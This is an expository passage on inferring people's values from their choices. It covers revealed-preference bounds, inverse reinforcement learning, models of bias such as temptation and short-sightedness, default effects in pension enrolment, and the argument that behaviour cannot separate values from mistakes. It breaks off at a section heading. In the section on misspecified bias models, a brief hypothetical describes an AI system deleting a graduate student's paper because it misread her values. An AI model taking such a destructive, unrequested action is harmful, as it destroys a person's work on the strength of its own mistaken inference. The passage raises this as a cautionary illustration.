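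The main argument for accepting a range is that a convenient assumption can produce a precise answer that is badly wrong. For example, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that wrongly setting a firm's scrap value to zero can reverse the sign of a subsidy's predicted effect. A range based on weaker assumptions is less likely to exclude the truth and lets readers see how much of the precise answer came from the data.

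### What consistency means

Revealed-preference axioms are rules that a person's choices must follow if they come from a single stable ranking. If a commuter takes the bus when she could have cycled, her choice shows that she likes the bus at least as much as the bicycle. If she later cycles when she could have driven, she likes the bicycle at least as much as the car. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) then rules out any choice showing that she strictly prefers the car to the bus, because her preferences would be circular.

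The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to use linear programming to test whether choices could come from consistent preferences. If the choices pass, the same calculation constructs a utility function that fits them, as Banzhaf explains in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (2026). The test needs several choices from each person, or from a group whose members share preferences. Analysts often have only one choice per person, and they can then use Manski's method, which works with the mix of rankings in a population.

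### Three options and six rankings

An employer pays for one travel benefit per employee, which can be a bus pass (a), a bicycle (b) or a parking space (c). It offers {a, b} to one random group of staff, and 70% choose a. It offers {b, c} to another random group, and 60% choose b. Next year it plans to offer everyone {a, c}, and it wants to know how many bus passes to buy.

Manski's approach treats each ranking as a response type. We assume that each employee's preferences are strict and transitive, so anyone who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c. This leaves six possible rankings of the three options. The shares of the three rankings with a above b must total 70%, the shares of the three with b above c must total 60%, and all six shares must total 100%. Many mixes of rankings satisfy these equations, including the three in this table.

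| Ranking, best first | Fewest choose a | Logit | Most choose a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 30% | 35.0% | 30% |
| a, c, b | 0% | 23.3% | 40% |
| b, a, c | 0% | 19.4% | 30% |
| b, c, a | 30% | 5.6% | 0% |
| c, a, b | 40% | 11.7% | 0% |
| c, b, a | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| **Choose a from {a, b}** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Choose b from {b, c}** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Choose a from {a, c}** | **30%** | **77.8%** | **100%** |

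The lower limit is 30% because 70% and 60% add up to 130%, so at least 30% of staff must rank both a above b and b above c, and by transitivity they rank a above c. The upper limit is 100% because only employees who rank c above b and b above a would have to prefer c to a, and the figures don't require there to be any. In both outer columns, 40% of staff rank the bicycle last and 30% rank it first. The two menus give no information about how these people compare a bus pass with a parking space, so all of them could prefer the bus pass, or all could prefer the parking space.

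With more options, we can find the limits by linear programming, as in Tian and Pearl's bounds. Every value between the limits is also possible, since we can mix the two outer columns in any proportion.

Logit gives a single answer by multiplying odds. The odds are 7 to 3 for a over b and 6 to 4 for b over c, so the odds for a over c are 3.5 to 1, a probability of 77.8%. The staff's choices give no reason to prefer this column to the others.

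Without transitivity, the employer learns nothing about the new menu. The 30% who rank a above b and b above c could still choose c over a, so the range becomes 0 to 100%. Even with transitivity, the range depends on the figures. If 90% had chosen a from the first menu and 90% had chosen b from the second, at least 80% would choose a over c, but if both figures had been 50%, the range would still be 0 to 100%.

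The method doesn't need a separate noise term. An employee with a sore knee may rank the bicycle last that day, and her ranking counts like any other. But the mix of rankings must be the same in every group, which random assignment makes a reasonable assumption here. The mix must also still be the same next year.

### What every menu together leaves open

An analyst interested in values may want to know people's full rankings, since a ranking reveals more about a person than one choice does. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) shows that with four or more options, even choices from every possible menu are not generally enough to identify the share of people with each ranking.

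For example, imagine two towns where everyone prefers any bus to any car. In the first town, half the people prefer the electric bus to the diesel one and the electric car to the petrol one, and the other half have the opposite preference in both cases. In the second town, half prefer the electric bus but the petrol car, and the other half prefer the diesel bus but the electric car. The two towns choose each option in the same proportions from every menu. They split evenly between the buses when both are available, take the only bus when there is just one, and split evenly between the two cars when there is no bus. Yet half the first town consistently prefers electric vehicles, perhaps because they care about clean air, while nobody in the second town does.

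We can learn some facts about welfare without knowing anyone's full ranking of the options. When two menus share no options, we can find how many people prefer the first by offering all the options together and counting those who choose from the first menu. Sher and colleagues extend this idea to comparisons of three menus. If people's rankings reflect their welfare, an analyst can therefore count the winners and losers from a change in the options.

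Following the same people across menus also narrows the bounds. If the employer had asked each employee both questions and found that 50% chose both a over b and b over c, the share choosing a over c would have to be between 50% and 80%. This assumes that nobody's ranking changed between the two questions.

### Budgets and prices

A person with a travel budget can choose among too many combinations of trips for an analyst to list every ranking of them. *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) solves this by cutting each budget line wherever another crosses it. All the combinations on one piece of a line carry the same information about preferences, so the analyst only needs to record which piece a person chooses from. This leaves finitely many consistent types, and linear programming gives the limits as before.

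Suppose each commuter spends 30 a week on bus trips at 2 and taxi rides at 4. The bus fare then rises to 4 and the taxi fare falls to 2. The old and new budget lines cross at five bus trips and five taxi rides.

Someone who took three bus trips and six taxi rides at the old prices could buy the same trips for 24 at the new prices, leaving 6 to spare. If she switched to six bus trips and three taxi rides, she would spend 30 on a combination that cost 24 at the old prices. Her two choices would then imply that she strictly prefers each combination to the other, which violates GARP. The same argument applies to anyone who took more than five taxi rides at the old prices, so all of them will still take more than five at the new prices. If they make up 40% of the town, the share taking more than five taxi rides after the change must be between 40% and 100%.

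Kitamura and Stoye place no limit on how much tastes vary between people. They also link prediction to testing by showing that a predicted pattern of demand lies within the bounds exactly when it and the observed choices could together come from people with consistent preferences. The employer could apply the same test next year. If only 20% of staff chose the bus pass over the parking space, no mix of consistent rankings could produce all three results, so either some preferences are inconsistent or the mix has changed.

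### Choices over time

When choices affect later options, observed choices leave one payoff per state undetermined, even if the analyst knows the discount factor and the noise distribution. Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume both are known in their main analysis but don't fix the undetermined payoffs. They find the largest and smallest effects a policy could have across all payoffs that reproduce the observed choices, then add mild restrictions to see how much the range narrows.

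Their simulated firm decides each period whether to be in a market. Demand is either high or low, and a subsidy cuts the cost of entry by 20%. They begin by assuming that staying out pays nothing, that entry costs and fixed costs are not negative, and that they know the firm's profits before these costs are subtracted. They then add limits on profits and entry costs. For example, the firm earns at least as much when demand is high as when it is low, and entering costs at least as much as one period's net profit. Finally, they assume that the scrap value is the same whether demand is high or low.

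| Assumptions | Change in chance of being in the market | Change in consumer surplus | Change in the firm's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic restrictions | −12.4 to 0 points | −0.17 to 0 | 0 to 1.82 |
| With limits on profits and entry costs | −12.4 to −3.4 points | −0.17 to −0.05 | 0.45 to 1.82 |
| With constant scrap value as well | −12.4 to −4.2 points | −0.17 to −0.06 | 0.64 to 1.82 |
| **True effect in the simulation** | **−6.4 points** | **−0.09** | **0.95** |

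The subsidy makes re-entry cheaper, so the firm loses less by leaving and spends less time in the market. The limits on profits and entry costs are enough to show that consumers lose on average and the firm gains, and assuming a constant scrap value adds little. In this example, the first two sets of assumptions also rule out the conventional scrap value of zero.

An application to 64 Colombian knitwear producers shows how bounds can reveal which assumption a policy conclusion depends on. An earlier study had ranked export subsidies by the extra export revenue they generated per peso spent. Subsidies on export revenue came first, then subsidies for the fixed costs of exporting, then subsidies for starting to export. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the revenue subsidy returns about 15.1 under every set of assumptions, because the producers' choices identify it. If the scrap value is constant,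 the other two return 11.9 to 12.6 and 8.9 to 9.4, which matches the original ranking. If scrap values can vary, these ranges widen to 11.7 to 13.3 and 7.9 to 12.9, so second and third place could be reversed. Even with a constant scrap value, the 90% confidence intervals for these two subsidies overlap, so their order isn't certain.

### The set of rewards that fit

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning use a similar method, collecting every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal into a "feasible set". *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also defines a version for imperfect behaviour, which includes every reward under which the person falls short of the best possible result by an amount within a known range. The set can be very large. For example, the basic version always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every action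 is then equally good.

A navigation app might observe a driver taking a free road for 30 minutes instead of a 20-minute road with a toll of 5. If she chose the best option for herself, and saving time never makes her worse off, a minute saved is worth between 0 and 0.5 to her. If her choice could have been worth as much as 1 less to her than the best option, a minute saved could be worth up to 0.6.

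The app must now choose for her between a free road and one with a toll of 2 that saves 10 minutes. If a minute is worth between 0 and 0.5, the toll road could leave her anywhere from 2 worse off to 3 better off than the free road, so choosing it risks a loss of 2 and choosing the free road risks a loss of 3. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) minimizes the largest possible loss, so if the app must pick one road, it should pick the toll road. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods select an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as correct. If such a method selected a value of 0.1 per minute, the app would choose the free road without warning that the driver might lose 3.

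The smallest achievable worst-case loss, 2 in this example, also measures how little the observed behaviour reveals about this decision. If a loss of 2 is unacceptable, the app's designers need more evidence about the driver or must accept a weaker guarantee. This rule may give too much weight to unlikely rewards, since few drivers place no value on their time. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the rewards. With good evidence about similar drivers, it may be better to weight the rewards by their probability, but that requires an assumption about how similar the drivers are.

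Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when the number of states is very large, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. They propose instead to score a given reward by how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible under that reward. A smaller shortfall means a better fit.

### When the range is too wide to use

A fair criticism of the bounds view is that decision-makers often need narrower answers than it provides. Banzhaf used a survey of residents of the Southern Appalachian Mountains to estimate how much they would pay to repair damage from acid rain. His bounds put the average household's value for one set of improvements between $44 and $210, while a mixed logit model, which lets tastes vary but assumes a form for the noise, gave $49. Under the bounds, a programme costing $30 per household would be worthwhile, but one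 costing $100 might or might not be. Under the logit estimate, the $100 programme would not be worthwhile, but that conclusion depends on assumptions that the survey may not support.

Analysts can sometimes narrow a range by using people's recorded characteristics, without assuming more about how people choose. Khandamiryan and Semenova (2026) develop a method for doing this. Suppose half the employer's staff live near the office. Among them, 90% choose a over b and 90% choose b over c, while among the rest the figures are 50% and 30%. The averages are still 70% and 60%. But the share choosing a over c is now between 80% and 100% for the first half and between 0% and 80% for the second, so the overall range narrows from 30% to 100% down to 40% to 90%.

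New menus can help even more. If a third random group chose from all three benefits, and 58% took the bus pass, 25% the bicycle and 17% the parking space, then between 58% and 83% would choose the bus pass over the parking space. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, suggest designing experiments this way. A streaming service, for instance, could choose which catalogues to show, and to how many users, to narrow the range for the catalogue it is considering. They also give conditions under which analysts can measure the sampling error in each end of the range, since estimates from few users may be far off.

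### When preferences are not consistent

The bounds still depend on consistency, which real choices often violate. Banzhaf expects violations of GARP in most data sets large enough to be useful. Adding an error term to each choice can explain them, but errors of any size could explain any choices under any utility function, making the range unlimited. He therefore uses the smallest errors that make the data consistent. In the Appalachian survey, these averaged about $0.75, compared with about $75 in the mixed logit model, and 97% of the observations needed no error. This suggests that the respondents were close to consistent. But people's actual errors may be larger, so the $44 to $210 range depends partly on the decision to use the smallest ones.

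Another response is to relax consistency gradually and report how the bounds change. If up to 10% of the employer's staff might have circular preferences, the lower limit for the bus pass falls from 30% to 20%, and if up to 30% might, it falls to zero. Readers can then decide how much inconsistency is plausible.

People may also be unable to rank some options. An employee who can't compare a bus pass with a parking space still has to pick one, and her choice doesn't show that she prefers it. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) allow for such cases by giving each option an upper and a lower utility, and they derive bounds on both utilities. They show that with a suitable outside variable, called an instrument, analysts can reject the hypothesis that everyone has a complete ranking, and they apply their methods to data from Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

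People can also make the same mistake consistently. An employee who wrongly believes that she must return the bicycle after a year might rank it last every time. Her choices would pass every revealed-preference test, and the analyst would record her false belief as a dislike of bicycles.

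## The behavioural view: build the mistakes into the model

Proponents of the behavioural view treat people's mistakes as causes of choice alongside their values. They argue that a false belief or a craving pushes choices the same way each time, so its effect doesn't average out over enough data as random noise does. An analyst who treats such mistakes as noise will infer the wrong values, and more data will only make her more confident in them.

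*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats the smoker as rational could predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

Suppose she smokes on 90% of days. Logit choice assigns higher utility to whatever a person does more often, so it puts the utility of smoking above that of not smoking by ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20. To find out how much of this comes from craving, we ask her each evening, when she has no craving, to choose for the next day. If she chooses to smoke on 31% of evenings, the utility of smoking is 0.80 below that of not smoking, and the craving accounts for the difference of 3.00. If we then use Pearl's action step to set the craving to zero, the model predicts that she would smoke on 31% of days. This correction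 assumes that her evening choices reflect her values and are as noisy as her daytime ones.

Noise is also a poor description of misjudgement. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, so she probably wanted to finish on time. But a model that treats mistakes only as noise can't rule out that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

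### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues wrote computer models of people who plan ahead but may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Their simulated choosers follow the logit rule, and some discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to a person today, so she prefers $100 now. If she is choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, she prefers to wait for the $110, because it is worth $3.44 to her today and the $100 is worth $3.23. But if she can choose again on day 30, she will prefer the $100.

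A "naive" chooser doesn't expect to change her mind, whereas a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. In the main example, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the doughnut shops and she eats there instead. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts.

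The same tastes can produce both routes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café is worth 14. The nearer doughnut branch is 3 steps from the start and the second is 4. The café is 6 steps away by the short route, two steps past the second branch, and 8 by the long one. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 14/7 = 2 by the short route and the nearer doughnut has one of 6/4 = 1.5, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, a doughnut has its full value of 6 and the café only 14/3 = 4.67, so she goes in.

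Beth knows that the short route would end in a doughnut, which counts for 6/5 = 1.2 at the start. The long route to the café counts for 14/9 = 1.56, slightly more than the nearer doughnut, so she takes it.

The routes also limit how much the café can be worth. Alice's route makes sense if the café is worth between 10.5 and 18. Below that range she would have gone to the nearer doughnut branch, and above it she would have walked past the second one. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 13.5 and 18. If Alice knew about both branches and liked them equally, a model without temptation could explain her route only as noise, because anyone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch.

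### Weighing the explanations

Temptation isn't the only possible explanation, and the others imply different values.

| Route | Possible explanation | What she wanted most |
|---|---|---|
| Alice eats at the second doughnut branch | She gave in to temptation | The café |
| | She didn't know the nearer branch was open | A doughnut |
| | She prefers the second branch's doughnuts | That branch |
| Beth takes the long route to the café | She was avoiding temptation | The café |
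| | She was heading for the noodle shop, which was closed | Noodles |

Evans and colleagues use Bayesian inference to weigh such explanations. They describe each possible person by utilities, beliefs, impatience, level of noise, and type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). The program starts by treating all values within set limits as equally likely, then gives more weight to combinations that were more likely to produce the observed route. It assigns a probability to every combination, so the analyst can see how the inferred beliefs and tastes depend on each other. For example, Beth's route suggests a strong taste for noodles if she thought the noodle shop was open, but is no evidence of how much she likes them if she thought it was closed.

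An explanation is less probable if it works only for a narrow range of utilities. Temptation explains Alice's route only if she likes the café more than doughnuts, but not by so much that she could walk past the doughnuts. The model therefore gave temptation a lower probability than false beliefs or ordinary preferences when it had data from only one route.

More evidence can change the inferred preference. In another example, one person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking Beth's detour. The model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, although she ate there less often. This probability rose when the researchers assumed that high noise was less likely. A model without time inconsistency gave doughnuts as her preference and could account for the detour only as noise.

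### Comparing the model with people

Alice and Beth are fictional, so their true preferences can't be used to check the model. Evans and colleagues instead compared its answers with ordinary people's judgements.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's, after seeing two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café. They rated four explanations on a three-point scale, with giving in to temptation rated highest for Alice and avoiding it rated highest for Beth. In the second experiment, people saw one route with no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. The model's three leading kinds of explanation for each route matched the participants', and both ranked preferences and false beliefs above time inconsistency.

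In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips with two doughnut lunches, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café, compared with the model's 59%. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, about half the participants rejected the simplest answer, that she prefers the place where she eats most often.

These experiments are evidence that the model reasons about other people's choices roughly as we do. They are weaker evidence that it infers people's values correctly, because observers who too readily blame choices on temptation would agree with a model that makes the same error. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

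### What mistakes can reveal

Mistakes can also make a person's values easier to infer. A commuter who always takes the better option shows only which one she prefers. But if she errs more often when the options are closer in value to her, her error rate also shows how strongly she prefers one, which makes it possible to calculate utilities from logit choices.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that other biases can help in a similar way. In one of their examples, a rational driver, who plans well ahead, merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes to drive fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in lane if she prefers to go slowly, so an observer who knows she is short-sighted can tell which she prefers.

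Chan and colleagues tested eight biases, including optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness, in 20 small, randomly generated environments. The simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions, and the observer knew exactly which bias she had and how strong it was. After 30 steps, seven of the eight biases, each at its most helpful strength, led to better inferences than rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which includes loss aversion. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the seven biases made inference worse. The results therefore support modelling mistakes carefully, but they don't mean that irrational people are generally easier to understand.

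More recent work requires fewer assumptions about the mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only an upper limit on how much worse each person's behaviour is than the best possible. It finds all the rewards that satisfy everyone's limit.

Their method extends the feasible sets of the bounds view to several imperfect people. The driver in the earlier example refused to pay a toll of 5 to save 10 minutes. If her choice was worth at most 1 less to her than the best option, a minute is worth no more than 0.6. If a second driver with the same values pays 4 to save 10 minutes, and her choice is also within 1 of the best, a minute is worth at least 0.3. Together, the two choices imply that a minute is worth between 0.3 and 0.6.

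Kim and colleagues prove that adding people in this way never widens the set of possible rewards. If their behaviour is varied enough, the set can come close to what a perfect chooser would have revealed, even if none of them is close to perfect. But if the limits are wrong, the set can exclude the true reward. For example, if a minute is really worth 0.1 to both drivers, the second one lost 3 by paying the toll, and the range of 0.3 to 0.6 excludes the true value.

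### When the model of the mistakes is wrong

Inference from an incorrect model of how people choose can be worse than no inference at all. When Chan and colleagues treated a biased person as merely noisy, the estimate of her reward was sometimes worse than the observer's initial guess. But they also found evidence that the model doesn't have to be perfect, since an observer who knew the kind of bias but was wrong about its strength still did better than one who assumed only noise.

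Choosing the wrong kind of bias can do harm, as Shah and colleagues illustrate with the graduate student. If we attribute her late nights to hyperbolic discounting, we might conclude that she enjoys writing at night for its own sake. An AI system that believed this might delete her paper so that she could write it again.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses the problem mathematically. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results as showing that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. Even with unlimited data, a method that assumes logit choice will identify the best actions only if the person takes those actions most often. If not smoking is best for the smoker, she doesn't meet this condition, and the method wrongly infers that smoking is best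 for her.

Even when the best action is the most frequent one, the inferred strength of a preference can be wrong. Suppose a commuter prefers the bus to driving and takes it on 80% of days, however strong that preference is. A logit choice model then puts the utility of the bus ln 4 (about 1.39) above that of driving, whether she would pay a lot or almost nothing to avoid driving. The model ranks the options correctly, but its estimate of what she would lose if the bus stopped running could be far off.

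Small errors in the model can matter too. According to a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues, cited by Schwarzer and colleagues, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward when actions can vary continuously. Skalse and Abate consider a perfect model of human behaviour unrealistic, so their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how large the error in the reward will be for a given error in the model.

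### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody knows which biases a person has, it may be possible to learn them from examples. Computer scientists call the map from a person's reward function to their behaviour a planner. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network and then use it to infer rewards.

Learning both at once requires further assumptions, because a bias and a value can produce the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also needed a way to tell good planning from bad, and tried two. In one, they first trained the network on tasks where the person's reward was already known. In the other, they started by assuming that people are close to optimal, then used the data to find where they depart from it.

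Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated how a person plans, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. An exact model of a rational planner often did better, even though it was slightly wrong about the person. They concluded that researchers would need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

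Schwarzer and colleagues avoid this problem by skipping the planner. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. The examples might include people who plan badly or who gesture towards what they want. The method came close to the best achievable score on the benchmark that Shah and colleagues used, and it also worked on simulated robot tasks such as reaching for an object.

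With enough examples, no other method can do better on average from the same behaviour, provided that new people behave like those in the training data. The method will still make some errors. Suppose half the people in the training data who leave home late care about punctuality but misjudge the journey, and the other half don't care. If nothing else in their behaviour differs, the method will predict a moderate concern for punctuality for all of them, which is wrong for both groups.

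For human values, the harder problem is obtaining the known rewards. A researcher can tell someone to move a robot arm to a given spot and treat reaching it as the goal, but has no such record of what a commuter values. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason. To label real people's behaviour with their true rewards, the experimenters would first have to infer those rewards, and any mistake would carry over into the results.

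Analysts can also fix the values and infer the biases. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the analyst choose which parts of the model to fix and which to estimate. For example, an analyst could assume that a doctor wants to diagnose a disease correctly at low cost, and use the doctor's decisions to estimate how far the doctor's beliefs depart from what the test results justify. This approach works well when the goals are already clear, but it can't determine what they are.

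### What default choices reveal

Sometimes an analyst can see that something irrelevant has affected people's choices without knowing how. Defaults are a common example. Suppose 40% of a firm's new employees join its pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90% join when they have to opt out. At least half of new employees must be responding to the default, but they could be forgetful, busy or put off by the paperwork.

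Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what we can infer about preferences from such figures. We can sort the employees by response type, as with the commuters, using the default in place of the fare. If nobody would go against the default whichever way it was set, the 40% who opt in would also have stayed in if enrolled by default, and the 10% who opt out would not have joined if they had needed to opt in.

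| Response type | Share of employees | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Enrols under either default | 40% | To enrol |
| Enrols under neither default | 10% | Not to enrol |
| Follows the default | 50% | Unknown |
| Defies the default | 0% (assumed) | None to record |

Half the employees choose consistently, and 40 out of every 50 of them, or 80%, prefer to enrol. The calculation doesn't require anyone to have faced both defaults, but it depends on four assumptions:

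- The default has no effect on what people prefer. This would be false if employees took it as advice from their employer about how much to save.
- The two groups are alike apart from the default, as they would be if the firm assigned it at random.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- The default never pushes anyone away from the option it favours.

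If the last assumption is false, the 80% becomes a lower limit. For example, if 5% of employees defy the default, only 35% always enrol and 5% never do, so 87.5% of the consistent choosers prefer to enrol.

We can't infer the preferences of the other 50% from the four assumptions. The share of all employees who want to enrol could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of this group want to, to 90%, if all of them do. To get a single figure, we could assume that people who follow the default have the same preferences as those who don't, which would put the share at 80%.

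That assumption is often doubtful. Suppose half the employees are well paid, and 60% of them enrol when they have to opt in and 95% when they have to opt out. In the lower-paid half, 20% enrol when they have to opt in and 85% when they have to opt out. The averages are still 40% and 90%, but 92% of the consistent choosers in the better-paid half prefer to enrol, compared with 57% in the lower-paid half. The lower-paid employees are also more likely to follow the default. If followers have the same preferences as the consistent choosers at their own pay level, 69% of all followers prefer to enrol, and the figure for the whole firm falls to 75%.

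An experiment could provide more direct evidence. Suppose the firm sends a random group of employees a reminder and a simpler form. In this group, 55% join when they have to opt in and 80% when they have to opt out, so 75% now choose consistently instead of 50%. The increase of 25 percentage points consists of 15 points from people who prefer to enrol and 10 from people who don't. So 60% of those who stopped following the default prefer to enrol, and between 55% and 80% of all employees do. This assumes that the reminder and simpler form change nobody's preference and make nobody more likely to follow the default.

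Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in April 1998. Enrolment was 49% among employees hired before the change and 86% among those hired after it. About 63% of employees chose consistently, and 78% of these preferred to enrol. The figures for the rest, who follow the default, depend on what we assume about them.

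| Assumption about those who follow the default | Followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| No more likely to prefer enrolling than consistent choosers | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| Same preferences as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow it because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

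The data give some reason to reject the third row. In groups where more employees chose consistently, such as the better paid, a larger share of the consistent choosers preferred to enrol. This suggests that employees who follow the default are less keen on the plan. The last row assumes that an employee goes against the default only if the benefit to her is worth the trouble. On that model, those who follow the default are closer to indifferent, so their preferences are more evenly divided.

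All these estimates also assume that consistent choices reflect preferences. Goldin and Reck found some support for this assumption in how long people stayed at the firm. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups most likely to leave before then were also the least likely to prefer enrolling. Many of those who declined may therefore have had a good reason.

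But the young and low-paid employees who were least likely to prefer enrolling could have been more short-sighted. If an employee declines under either default because she always puts today's spending first, she would count as preferring not to enrol, even if she later regrets it. To correct for this, an analyst would need choices she made when less tempted to spend, and a reason to think those choices better reflect her values.

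## The sceptical view: choices cannot separate values from mistakes

Sceptics accept that people make mistakes but deny that we can tell from their choices which ones are mistakes. The smoker in the previous section might value smoking, or she might be addicted and want to stop. We treated her choices under craving as the mistakes because she chose differently in the evenings, when she had no craving. The same records also fit the opposite account, in which her evening choices are the mistakes because a person without a craving forgets how good a cigarette is.

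Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) give a mathematical argument for this doubt in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They show that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is compatible with any values, unless the analyst assumes something about how that person's values lead to behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a person has a reward function, R, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which contains all her rationality and all her mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation she could face, which amounts to her full response type. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume that the analyst already knows π, so the argument doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

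Suppose the smoker smokes each morning, when she has a craving, and throws away the rest of the pack each evening, when she doesn't. If she is addicted, she values not smoking, and her planner selects the better action in the evening but selects smoking in the morning whatever she values. If she enjoys smoking, she values it, and her planner selects the better action in the morning but selects throwing the pack away in the evening whatever she values. Both pairs of values and planner are compatible with π.

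The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward. Given a suitable planner, a smoker could behave in exactly the same way whether she loves cigarettes, hates them or cares only about stamps. The structural view also leaves some payoffs undetermined, but there the chooser is fully rational, and observing her under new conditions can determine most of them. New conditions can't help here, because the policy π already includes what she would do under them.

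This ignorance can lead anyone acting on her behalf to choose badly. Suppose an assistant must either hide her cigarettes or offer her one, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. Either choice might lose her 2 compared with the right one. Tossing a coin loses her 1 on average, whatever she values. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that no way of acting can guarantee a better result in general. For every way of acting, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

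They compare their result to David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be. The result also has a statistical form. To calculate how probable the smoker's behaviour is if she values her health, the analyst must average over the planners she might have, weighted by how likely each one is, and the analyst can't get those weights from her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the odd explanations

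In other fields, preferring simple explanations gets around results like this one. Infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, for example, but scientists usually choose a simple one and often predict the eleventh point well. In an earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong writes that he initially expected simplicity to help with values too.

It doesn't, because some absurd pairs are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three:

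- The indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero for everything. On this account the smoker values nothing and behaves as she does anyway.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. She wants to smoke every morning, wants to throw the pack away every evening, and never makes a mistake.
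- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. She hates everything she does and always does the worst thing she can.

Every compatible pair also has a reversed version. If −p is the planner that treats each reward as though it had the opposite sign, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose we think the smoker values her health and protects it except when she has a craving. The claim that she wants to ruin her health and mistakenly protects it every evening fits her behaviour equally well.

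To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Whichever compatible pair has the shortest program, running its planner on its reward gives π. A few more lines of code turn π into the indifferent planner, by making the program ignore its input, or into the greedy pair, by giving a reward of 1 to any action that matches π. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and these extra lines take 100, each of the three absurd pairs takes at most 1,000,100 bits, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than they are. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity also can't distinguish the smoker's values from their opposite.

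Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Requiring the reward to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and requiring the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, since the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as π. Some people have suggested that planner and reward should be about equally complex, which would exclude the three absurd pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an analyst could meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

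### What the proof leaves to a conjecture

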